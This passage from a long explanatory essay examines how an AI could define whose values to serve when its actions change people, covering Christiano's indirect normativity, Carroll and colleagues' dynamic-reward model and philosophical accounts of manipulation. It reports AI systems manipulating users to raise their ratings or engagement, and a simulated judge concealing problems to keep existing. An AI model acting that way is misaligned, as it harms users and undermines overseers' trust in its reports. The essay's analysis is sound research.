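Christiano (2012) tried to define this process precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The definition starts from a mathematical description of a particular person and places a simulation of them in a protected setting, with an extremely powerful computer and as much time to think as they want. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the simulated person finally writes down. As in QACI, nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI only has to reason about what it would produce. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

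He later explained that he had moved on because an AI might be quite capable of gaining power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, as a critic had told him at the time. He also said the simulated people would live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

### A chain of ordinary people

The next version relies on people who could really come to exist and whose AI protects them while they think. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mainly discuss how to get an AI to report what it knows about things people can't see, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. In an appendix, they sketch how honest answers to simple questions like this might be enough to define a good goal.

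Applied to Marta, the sketch works as follows.

1. The AI considers many actions, each of which leads to a different Marta tomorrow. In one case it locks the front door tonight, and in another it doesn't.
2. Today's Marta asks about these possible people. Has she eaten? Is she hurt? Is the woman on the camera really her? The AI has to answer honestly.
3. Marta picks the one she would most trust to take over the judging, called H1. She looks only at what happened during that day and doesn't try to work out its consequences for the distant future. She could also pick somebody else, for instance if she expected to die.
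4. H1 picks H2 in the same way. H1 doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict her choice.
5. After a great many links, the AI predicts how much the last person, H_limit, would like each action it could take today, and chooses the one she would like most.

In a later online discussion, Christiano illustrated the chain using years. He might not be able to tell whether things were going well for someone in 2030, so he would rely on a person in 2029 to judge. He would trust that person because someone in 2028 had already judged that 2029 was going well. He called this "definitely a bit scary", but no worse than what people do now when they steer their own lives from year to year.

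The comparison with ordinary life is fair, but it sets a low standard. Suppose each daily link has one chance in 10,000 of going wrong unnoticed. After ten years, the chance that every link has held is about 69%. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could accumulate and regard this as an unavoidable risk. They also assume that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources for them, and that people are content for it to wait until they have decided what they want. If a competitor's AI forced Marta to decide quickly, she would lose the time the chain is supposed to give her.

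### Protecting each link

Honest answers to simple questions don't protect the chain from subtle manipulation. Marta can find out whether she will have eaten tomorrow, but she may not recognise a conversation that will alter her values in five years. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips and designs a ten-second advertisement. A viewer notices nothing wrong for the next five years, then decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them.

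They suggest comparing this future with others, which doesn't require the AI to explain the trick or even notice it. The viewer could have seen many different advertisements, and beforehand he had no strong preference among them. In nearly all of those futures, he thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad. The AI should therefore go by what he would conclude across the futures that look equally good to him now, so the version of him the marketer persuaded counts for very little.

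But sometimes the unusual future is the right one. Suppose people think clearly only in air much like today's, and in other mixtures slowly go mad without any visible symptom. Most possible mixtures would then lead to madness, and averaging over them would mean accepting the mad conclusions as correct. Christiano and colleagues would set the average aside if given an argument for doing so, for example that one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They would not set it aside in favor of whatever would have happened by default, because the default may contain other manipulators, such as Marta's cousin with the pyramid scheme.

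The AI might also manipulate the people in the chain, because making future people easy to please may be simpler than earning money for them in a competitive economy. The proposed defence is to have each person judge a possible future other than their own, so that pleasing a future's inhabitants doesn't raise that future's score.

All this requires the AI to work out what would have happened if it, or some adversary, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even after someone has found a way to get honest answers. One reader also worried that the chain might lead through futures the AI considers very improbable and has no practical reason to understand. Christiano replied that he hoped to rely on people very similar to those who will actually exist. Relying on such people makes prediction easier but limits how far the chain can move Marta towards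 an ideal.

### Whether one mind can compare every life

Brandt and Railton assume that a person could take in everything relevant and then compare possible lives. David Sobel doubts this in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). People can know what some lives are like only by living them, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. For example, part of growing up in a closed religious community is not knowing what else one could have done. Marta could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before the next one begins, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would look back on the sheltered life with knowledge that nobody living it could have.

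Sobel also suspects that an idealized person might be so superior to us that she would regard an ordinary human life much as we regard life after severe brain damage. The ideal Marta might advise the real Marta that she would be better off dead. Railton's proposal to take the ideal person's advice instead of copying her wants doesn't help, because here the advice itself is bad.

Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) argues that people's characters limit what they can appreciate. To appreciate every life she might lead, Marta would need abilities and a temperament she doesn't have. It isn't clear why the real Marta should accept the verdict of such an altered person.

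J. David Velleman raised a different difficulty in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988). The same facts can be represented vividly in many ways. A table of figures, a photograph and a story can all inform Marta accurately about pig farming, but they will probably move her by different amounts. Telling her everything doesn't settle which form to use, so whoever chooses it has power similar to that of the billionaire's valet when he chose the photographs.

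The order in which Marta learns things may matter too. Painting may seem slow to her if she spends a month with the feed before learning to paint well, while the feed may seem shallow if she learns to paint first. She eventually has the same information and experiences either way, but she may reach different conclusions about how to spend an evening.

A designer doesn't need to solve all of these problems. Marta can learn that her paints are toxic without living every possible life, and she would probably react the same way whether she heard it on Monday or on Friday. The criticisms matter most for questions that idealisation is supposed to answer better than the simpler baselines do, such as whether a new taste is an improvement.

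### Why one ideal should count and another should not

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long treated something like this view as his best guess about what makes things valuable. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he explains why he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

The view looks most convincing when someone has made a factual mistake. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. Learning the truth would correct his belief without changing his values. But people mostly hope that reflection will settle conflicts among their values, and Carlsmith argues that facts alone can't do that.

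Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces around tiny, mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe says this is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe would rather have puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have understood something precious, or he may have become an alien, and Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell which.

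We need a way to judge which procedures produce a trustworthy galaxy Joe. Carlsmith considers basing this judgment on the facts, the person's present attitudes, or the attitudes they would have after idealisation. The facts don't determine whether one should decide when calm or when passionate, or how much weight to give a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition.

Using present attitudes fits the idea that people should be in charge of their own values. It is also what Yudkowsky does when he refers to the people we wish we were. But Marta may be torn about how she wants to reflect, just as she is torn about her evenings. And if her present views determine how she should reflect, she can't be wrong about it. Some people would choose to stop asking questions early, and so keep their false beliefs forever.

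If we appeal instead to the views she would have after idealisation, we need to specify which idealisation, and the definition becomes circular. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help. Someone who could brainwash Marta into loving paperclips could probably also make her remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight. The contented Alice passes this test too, since she endorses the process that led her to fast food.

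Carlsmith allows that different procedures might agree. He supposes, for example, that few of his possible selves would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as they can. Where the procedures disagree, he concludes that a person's hypothetical selves have only as much authority as the person chooses to give them. This is a bigger problem for the theory of value than for its use in engineering, because a designer can accept a procedure that is better than the alternatives without it being the only correct one. But choosing that procedure is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

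### What idealisation may do to the person

Dai has proposed an arrangement resembling Christiano's 2012 formalisation. A computer would run complete copies of human brains in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company. An AI's final goal would refer to what these simulated people concluded after reflection. Simulating them would at first take too much computing power, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. If the real people became corrupted, the AI might later be able to stop relying on them and work out the goal directly.

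Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the copies could be inaccurate predictions of real people, or could stay sane for only an hour from some starting state. Such a copy might be useful for a short task but unreliable for a thousand years of moral philosophy. Passing notes between fresh copies, as in QACI, would help only if the notes recorded everything each copy had learned.

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes about decision theory and AI, suggested that an idealised Marta might also conclude she is probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Dai added that she might look after herself and neglect the person she is supposed to represent. If Marta is somewhat selfish, a simulated Marta who decides what a powerful AI will do may ask for something that benefits simulated Martas. More reflection wouldn't correct this if selfishness is among the values she would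 keep.

The chain of ordinary people was partly meant to avoid the problem, since Christiano hoped that nobody in it could tell their situation from normal life. But a version of the problem returns if someone late in the chain realises that things went wrong years earlier. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different path and she will never exist, so she has a motive to say that all is well. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

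Rohin Shah raised another objection, that a sheltered person may judge badly because she is sheltered. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people but quickly changed his mind after volunteering to undergo it. Shah would often trust real people in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from a distance.

Christiano replied that the idealised person chooses her own experiences, so she can undergo anything she thinks would improve her views. Dai agreed and saw this as an important advantage over real people, who have to face strange new situations before they are ready. Shah withdrew his objection to idealised people in general, but still suspected that someone might refuse to be waterboarded even if the experience mattered for a decision she had to make on someone else's behalf.

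Dai thinks that reflection goes wrong fairly often. He wasn't sure whether people should discover their values through experience or by deliberating, and answered that they should deliberate about that first. He also thinks idealised humans are not perfectly safe, and would like researchers to find out what doing philosophy consists of, so that an AI could do it well without copying human weaknesses. Nobody has yet explained how to write that down, and Dai doubted that there would be time.

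### Choosing the room

Even if Marta chooses her own experiences, the designers have to decide how she starts. They have to choose what to put in the room, and nearly anything they choose could influence her. If the room contains the feed, she may be unable to stop watching. If it doesn't, she has to judge the feed from a description, and whoever writes it could influence her. Trying the feed would also change her slightly before she makes her next choice.

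Carlsmith's examples show how hard it is to exclude corrupting influences and nothing else. He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and a machine that produces bliss, whose users come to believe that nothing else matters as much. Both the readers and the users will say that they have learned something. If the designers of the reflection exclude the novel, they have decided in advance that it corrupts people, which is one of the questions the reflection was supposed to answer.

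One possible rule is to distrust any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. This rule would exclude a hypnotist who can make Marta believe anything. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home town in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. A dangerous idea may also persuade because of its content, and the rule would allow it.

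Christiano favours something closer to a list of approved influences, which people would draw up in advance. Marta might put her sister, the library and the choir on hers. Christiano credits Dai with pointing out that this may be hard because people's views develop largely through contact with other people, who compete for attention and status and may have AI advisers too. The opinions of Marta's sister may come from someone else's assistant. If Marta removes her sister from the list to be safe, she loses someone who could have told her she was making a mistake.

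Designers could depend less on any one room by imagining several. All would exclude drugs, threats and an AI with a stake in the answer, but they would differ in Marta's company, her reading and the order of events. The assistant could then act on the conclusions Marta reached in nearly all of them, much as Yudkowsky wanted to act only where wishes agree. She would presumably refuse toxic paints in every room. But she might choose painting in the rooms where she spent the first month with a teacher, and the feed in the rooms where she spent it alone with a tablet.

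## Comparing the definitions on one worked case

Each definition of the reference human produces a different version of Marta, and these versions would disagree about how she should spend her evenings. Expressing their opinions as numbers makes it easier to see which definitions would rule out the feed and what else they would rule out.

### A model in which the person can change

The standard model of an AI's decisions is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and one fixed reward function scores the step. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues add the person to this model. They write θ for the person's cognitive state and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. Its main parts are

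T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

R_θ(s, a, s′)

T gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ is the person's reward function in state θ.

A single evening therefore has as many scores as there are possible Martas, including Martas who weren't there that evening. Before the AI can maximise anything, its designers have to decide whose score to use at each step t:

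Σ_t R_?(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in which reward function they use to judge the AI's actions and in whether they also restrict what the AI may do. They assume that the designers already know every reward function and how the AI's actions would change it, which is far more than real designers know. The problems they find arise even with this knowledge, so better data would not remove them.

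### Eight ways to score one year

The following numbers are invented. On the day someone installs the assistant, Marta rates an evening of painting 6 and an evening with the feed 1. If the assistant draws her to the feed, she ends up rating painting 2 and the feed 10. If it stays silent, she still drifts slightly towards the feed and ends up rating painting 5 and the feed 3.

Suppose the assistant has only two plans for the year. It can leave her alone, and she paints every evening, or it can keep showing her clips, and she spends every evening on the feed. Under either plan, her ratings stay as they were for 100 evenings and then change all at once. The scores below are for one evening, except the real-time reward scores, which are totals for the year.

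| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count | Left alone, painting | Influenced, feed | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Marta at the end of the year | 5 | 10 | Influences her |
| Real-time reward | Marta as she is each evening | 1,925 | 2,750 | Influences her |
| Initial reward | Marta on the first day | 6 | 1 | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Marta under a silent AI | 5 | 3 | Leaves her alone |
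| Constrained real-time reward | Marta as she is each evening, with influence forbidden | 5 | Forbidden | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Marta tonight, about tonight only | 6 | 1 | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Marta the designers choose | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every Marta, none of whom may lose | 6, 5 and 2 | 1, 3 and 10 | Leaves her alone |

*Final reward* assumes that people judge things best in hindsight. But Marta will look back as a different person under each plan, so by choosing a plan the assistant also chooses who will judge it. Carroll and colleagues find that this definition constrains an AI the least. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, even an AI that plans only one step ahead does best by manipulating him, because he gives his rating after he has changed. They think ordinary training on human feedback resembles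 this, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Under *real-time reward*, influencing Marta lowers the total score at first. For the first 100 evenings she is still unchanged, and each evening in front of the feed scores 5 points less than painting would have. After that, each evening scores 5 points more. The gains make up for the losses by evening 200, so the assistant influences her if it plans for longer than that and leaves her alone if it plans for less. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases where the person has two possible selves and the change can't be reversed. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the changed self can average a higher reward than the unchanged self could. They regard recommender systems trained for long-run engagement as the closest real example.

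Maximizing real-time reward can even lead an AI to act against a preference that a person holds both before and after being influenced. In another of the paper's examples, someone rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After being influenced, they rate the same two things 25 and 20. They prefer being left alone both times, but the AI influences them at every step except the last, because the 20 they give to being influenced afterward is higher than the 5 they first gave to being left alone.

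One might object that the first Marta should rate the feed far below 1 if she really minded losing her evenings for good. Carroll and colleagues answer a similar defence of real-time reward by pointing out that it lets one self adjust its scores to outweigh another's. The Marta who loves the feed could then mark painting down just as steeply, and both could keep making their scores more extreme without limit.

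*Initial reward* protects Marta here, but that protection depends on who she was at the start. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts to serve him, and later loses interest by chance, the AI will turn him back into one. The paper also adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. Scoring by the original self was supposed to remove any reason to change the person, but here it requires the assistant to change Derek. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the assistant still serves the earlier Derek and keeps encouraging him to write.

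The same problem can affect a whole population. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of assistants and users, assistants with a strong influence kept users from adapting when conditions changed. The model makes the strong assumption that each situation has a best set of values.

*Natural shifts reward* uses the silent-AI baseline, and it too would have the AI push Derek into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition if left alone. *Constrained real-time reward* goes further and forbids the AI to make the person's reward function develop differently from how it would have if the AI had stayed silent. Carroll and colleagues found that doing nothing was usually the only policy this allowed. It might even forbid the AI to keep Marta's paper stocked, if a steady supply made her slightly fonder of painting.

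A *myopic* assistant considers only tonight, so it has no reason to change Marta for the sake of later ratings. It can still change her as a side effect. If the first Marta would rate the clip about mixing greens 7, the assistant shows it, because it ignores how the clip will affect her taste next month. Once she has changed, the assistant prefers the feed by 10 to 2. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that chooses one video at a time, according to how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session. They show that it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose if its engineers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices and its predictions are accurate enough.

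*Privileged reward* treats one version of the person as the correct one. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example, and so would be a decision to serve Marta as she was at thirty. The result is only as good as the choice of version, and the dispute is over which version to choose.

### Letting every self object

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. The letters UD stand for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires that no reachable self does worse by its own standards than if the AI had done nothing:

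EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as the person in state θ would score it, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

The feed fails this test because the first Marta loses 5 points an evening from it and the silent-AI Marta loses 2. The test allows some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either one.

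Such agreement is probably rare, and the selves with a veto include some that nobody would want to consult. Suppose Marta, left alone, paints six evenings a week and watches the feed on Sundays, and the assistant could find her a Sunday painting class. The first Marta's total for the week would rise from 37 to 42, and the silent-AI Marta's from 33 to 35, but the total for the Marta who loves the feed would fall from 22 to 14. That last Marta would exist only if the assistant had manipulated her, yet her objection prevents it from suggesting the class.

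Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be of much use. They built their tiny examples to expose failures, so the paper doesn't show how often those failures would occur in a real product. They take some hope from the fact that people help each other acceptably without any theory of which self to serve.

### Averaging the selves

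A softer approach would give each self a share of the decision. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that someone whose values will change should choose by a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value. To keep the arithmetic short, give the first Marta a weight of w and the Marta at the end of the year the rest:

Feed: 1w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

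Painting: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

The two are equal when w is one half. If the first Marta has less weight than that, the assistant draws her to the feed, and if she has more, it leaves her alone. We can't work out from the ratings what the weights should be.

Averaging also assumes that a 10 from one Marta means twice as much as a 5 from another. Suppose the Marta who loves the feed had used lower numbers, rating painting 0.8 and the feed 4. She would still like the feed five times as much as painting, but final reward would now favour leaving her alone, by 5 to 4, and so would real-time reward over any length of time. Both notions therefore fail the rescaling test. Initial reward and ParetoUD pass it because they compare each Marta's ratings only with her own.

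### The music teacher

Jonas is thirteen and watches television every evening. He rates watching television 6 and playing the cello 1. A good teacher takes him on, and a year later he rates television 2 and the cello 10. Without her, he would have rated television 5 and the cello 3, since some of his friends were starting a band and he would have become a little curious.

Jonas's case has the same numbers as Marta's, with television in place of painting and the cello in place of the feed, so every rule gives the same answer as before. Jonas gets the lessons under final reward and real-time reward. He keeps watching television under initial reward, natural shifts, the constrained version, myopic reward and ParetoUD. Most people would probably want the assistant to leave Marta alone and the teacher to go ahead with the lessons, but no rule that uses only these numbers can produce both results.

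Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with the same numbers, but about Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa with her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she never wants to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer always to nudge her, even when she is tired and would object. In this case, many people side with the Diana who has exercised, or at least hesitate. Carroll and colleagues also hesitate, because the tired Diana may have every right to be left in peace.

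An obvious reply is that the model leaves something out. They accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant and write it down for an assistant that has to deal with hobbies, politics and holidays. That seems right as a warning to engineers, but it doesn't explain what is missing in the cases of Marta and Jonas. Snobbery about the feed may be part of why the two cases seem different. But the value of the activity can't be the whole explanation, because it would not have justified the teacher in hypnotising Jonas to get the same result.

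### Asking which changes a person would accept

Jonas may dislike the cello but like the idea of becoming someone who plays it. A rating of tonight's options doesn't capture that wish. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, think any ethics of preference change has to take account of meta-preferences, such as the wish to be rid of a racist instinct. They distinguish these from *preference-change preferences*, which concern how one comes to want something. Marta might be happy to grow fonder of film but object to an assistant causing this by showing her clips every night.

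The dynamic-reward model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score only actions and events in the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting them also score the change from one reward function to another. Suppose the first Jonas gives 8 points an evening to becoming a musician through lessons, and the first Marta gives −4 points to having an assistant remake her taste. Scored by the first self's reward function, the cello now gets 1 + 8 = 9 against 6 for television, while the feed gets 1 − 4 = −3 against 6 for painting. The teacher goes ahead and the assistant doesn't, which is the result most people wanted.

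So meta-preferences supply something that the ratings lacked, but they also need weights. If becoming a musician were worth only 4 points to Jonas, the cello would score 5 and he would stay with the television. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If someone hates running but vaguely feels that they ought to enjoy it, that feeling is not a request to be turned into a runner.

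People's meta-preferences can also conflict. When Diana is tired, she has one view of being nudged, and when she isn't, she has the opposite view. Each view applies to both states. Her calmer or more energetic self isn't necessarily the one to trust. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge at emotional moments, and they cite research in which emotional choices were more consistent than unemotional ones. If Diana were asked which of her moods should decide, her answer would be a third-order preference, which might also depend on her mood.

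An assistant can manipulate meta-preferences as well as tastes. Suppose the designers let it change Marta in any way that she accepts at the time. It could spend January persuading her that sensible people don't worry about where their tastes come from. In February it could start showing her the clips, and she would not object. The designers could prevent this by consulting only the meta-preferences she had on the first day, but that has the same drawbacks as serving any other past self.

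### Endorsement afterwards

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also want to govern how people's preferences develop. They object that doing nothing always passes the ParetoUD test, so an AI that followed the test would often do nothing. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and sense of identity to broad values. Marta may want the feed tonight and still think of herself as a painter, and a single rating of 6 or 1 can't show both. The AI would try to increase the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate that, and meta-preferences would limit how it may change the person.

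One of these limits is *inner coherence*. The AI may not cause too much conflict between the layers, added up over time:

Σ_t γ^t · D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

D_coh measures how far the layers disagree at time t, γ is a discount for later conflict, and ε is the amount that the designers tolerate. Another is *reflective endorsement*. The person as they are at the end, in state θ_T, looks back over the whole history τ, and their dissatisfaction with it must stay below a limit:

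D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

These limits would detect clumsy influence. If Marta were only partly won over by the feed, and felt guilty each time she passed the drawer with her brushes in it, both limits would be broken. After a complete change, she would easily meet the endorsement limit, because she would rate the feed 10 and the painting she gave up 2, and so have no regrets. Once she also stopped thinking of herself as a painter, her layers would agree again. A quick and thorough conversion is therefore more likely to stay within the limits than a slow or partial one.

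Reflective endorsement therefore can't rule out brainwashing, just as an idealised Marta's approval couldn't. Kanwal and Tran's requirements also include firm contact with the facts and limits on manipulation. But those two requirements would have to distinguish Marta from Jonas, since he also looks back without regret.

Later disapproval can mislead too. Jonas might play happily for twenty years, lose his place in an orchestra, and decide out of bitterness that he should have stayed with television. It would be odd to conclude that giving him the lessons had wronged him.

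### Consent beforehand

Consent given before a change avoids the main weakness of endorsement given afterwards, because the change can't have produced the consent. Jonas agreed to the lessons, but nobody asked Marta about the feed. Diana could tell her trainer at breakfast to ignore her in the evening. Alice's instruction about unhealthy food was similar, and an assistant bound by it should not have soothed her worries.

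The designers would have to word the question themselves and get Marta's consent before the assistant had any chance to influence her. Even then, she might not be able to imagine what she was agreeing to. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they teach people something they could not otherwise have known and change who they are. Jonas can picture the practice and perhaps the applause, but at thirteen he can't know what it is like to care about a Bach suite. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway. His consent was about as well informed as it could have been, but he still hated the life.

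So it matters whether people can withdraw their consent. If the later self can cancel the agreement, Alice cancels hers the first evening she wants fast food. If the later self can't, Derek has to go on writing poems, and Alice can't order chips even after a doctor tells her to put on weight. An agreement that lapses after a month, or lists its exceptions, would help with cases like the doctor's orders, which Alice could have thought of beforehand. Asking for new consent at every small step would help Derek, who could stop early. It would help Marta less, because the assistant would already have changed her nine times before she consented to the tenth step.

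Requiring consent would also rule out many changes that people are glad about. Hardly anyone agreed in advance to love their native language or the songs their parents played in the car. A friend who shares a record doesn't ask permission to change someone's taste in music, and few people would expect them to.

Marta could instead consent to a way of changing and leave the outcome open. She might accept lessons, arguments and new experiences that she seeks out herself, and refuse anything that works without her noticing. Franklin and colleagues suggest similar limits, citing two sources. The philosopher Ben Colburn thinks subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want, and a draft of the European Union's AI Act would ban subliminal techniques where they distort behaviour and cause harm. Marta wouldn't have to predict what she will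 come to love, but she would have to say which methods she objects to. A rule against hidden influence might not cover the nightly clips, which were never hidden from her.

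## Telling manipulation from honest counsel

Marta and Jonas have the same numbers, but they changed in different ways. Designers could therefore define a human as unhacked if their values changed in the right way, instead of choosing which version of a person to serve. The assistant could serve Marta as she is today, including any tastes she has picked up from it, as long as it influenced her only through *counsel*, meaning legitimate influence on a person's beliefs or goals. It would not have to work out what a different version of her would have wanted. But it would need a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have proposed many since the 1970s without agreeing on one.

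### Tests for manipulation

One test for manipulation is whether the AI benefits, since manipulators usually want something. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) call an AI's message manipulative if it gets a response that benefits the AI by bypassing the person's rational deliberation, putting them in a faulty mental state, or making them worse off if they refuse. "Benefit" can mean a better score on the AI's own training objective, which designers can often check. Kenton and colleagues require a benefit so that plain mistakes don't count as manipulation.

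Gaining from someone's change of mind is not suspicious in itself. Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Manipulation can also happen without an incentive, since an untrained system that behaves at random could manipulate someone by chance, though this is very unlikely.

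Intent is a similarly unreliable test, because a good teacher also plans to change people's minds. A definition of manipulation without intent would cover an AI that does something harmful and covert once while trying actions at random. But if the definition requires intent, designers have to find a plan inside a system whose model of the world they usually can't read. Kenton and colleagues leave intent out, citing the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even people can manipulate without being aware that they intend to.

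Another idea is that manipulation is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers subliminal advertising but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows what is going on. Most people who are being guilt-tripped know it too. Carroll and colleagues would say that someone who knows about an influence and doesn't assent to it is being coerced, but "coercion" seems a strong word for nagging.

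Covertness is also hard to define for software, because almost no one fully understands how it works. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the person has to know how the AI makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or only that an AI is there. If anything was hidden from Marta, it was that the nightly clips would together change her taste, and the assistant may not have foreseen that either.

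Designers most want to prevent harm, but harm isn't a reliable sign of manipulation. Someone who tells a drunk friend that his car keys are lost has tricked him for his own good, and an honest adviser can ruin a client with the best advice available at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a harder case, in which a surgeon knows that patients agree to an operation more readily if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. She has to choose one wording, so some people conclude that choosing the more persuasive one can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia replies that being unable to avoid influencing people doesn't excuse every way of doing it, just as passengers who can't avoid bumping into each other on a crowded underground train aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

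On many accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages, at least as films portray them, but misses flattery, guilt and peer pressure, which leave people able to think. If it means any influence that isn't rational, it wrongly includes showing a smoker graphic pictures of diseased lungs, which may tell them nothing new, and dressing up for an interview, which gives an employer hardly any evidence of what the applicant is usually like. Manipulators can also use a person's reasoning. A candidate with no religious belief who quotes the Bible relies on voters to infer that he shares their values.

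*Trickery* accounts, which are meant to fix this, hold that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential view and says it avoids counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but argues that it fails too. Nagging is again a problem, because the nagged parent need not end up with a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

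Trickery accounts also need a standard for what is faulty. Robert Noggle's version, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes as the most significant of its kind, uses the influencer's own standards. On this account, someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory doesn't manipulate a friend by frightening her into believing it, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. This exception is worrying for AI because the model Williams and colleagues trained almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. If the standard is objective instead, designers have to say which desires are correct. They can judge beliefs by whether they are true, but that test can't settle whether Marta is wrong to love the feed.

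Kenton and colleagues combine bypassed reason, trickery and pressure, so their definition misses fewer cases than any one of these criteria would alone. But it also covers sad stories, jokes that briefly mislead the listener and films with a twist. They accept some of this because, for safety, they would rather know about each case even when the influence does the person good. The definition is sensible for flagging possible manipulation, but if it were used to test whether Marta's present values count, it would disqualify anyone who had been moved by a novel the assistant recommended.

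### Ann, Beth and the history of a value

When a person has changed, philosophers who write about autonomy ask which of that person's desires are their own. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains Harry Frankfurt's influential account, on which a desire is your own if you want to have it, want it to lead to action, and have no higher-level objection to wanting this. A smoker's craving fails the test if he wishes it would go away. Marta's desire to watch the feed every night also fails if she hates having it. But if she loves the feed and is happy that she does, her desire passes however she came to have it, because the test depends only on how her desires fit together now.

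Alfred Mele's best-known case is an objection to this view. Cyr retells it in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth then stays late at the office to review a manuscript.

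Beth's desires now support each other exactly as Ann's do, so any test based only on how a person's desires fit together now must give the same result for both women. Most people want to say that only Ann's values are her own. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, reports that Frankfurt appears to accept that the two don't differ. The philosopher David Shoemaker suggests that brainwashed people lack the ability to examine and revise their implanted values. Weimer answers that a competent brainwasher could leave that ability intact but make the new values so central that Beth would judge everything else by them and seldom think to examine them.

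The alternative is to require that a desire have a suitable history. John Christman originally proposed that a desire is your own if you approved of the way it developed, or would have approved, and your approval wasn't due to irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. The old Beth would never have approved of the dean's plan, so her new desires aren't her own by this test, as expected. Christman later proposed that a desire is yours if you don't feel alienated from it after reflecting at length on it and on how you came to have it. Weimer objects that it is the present person who reflects, and the new Beth may well feel grateful to the dean.

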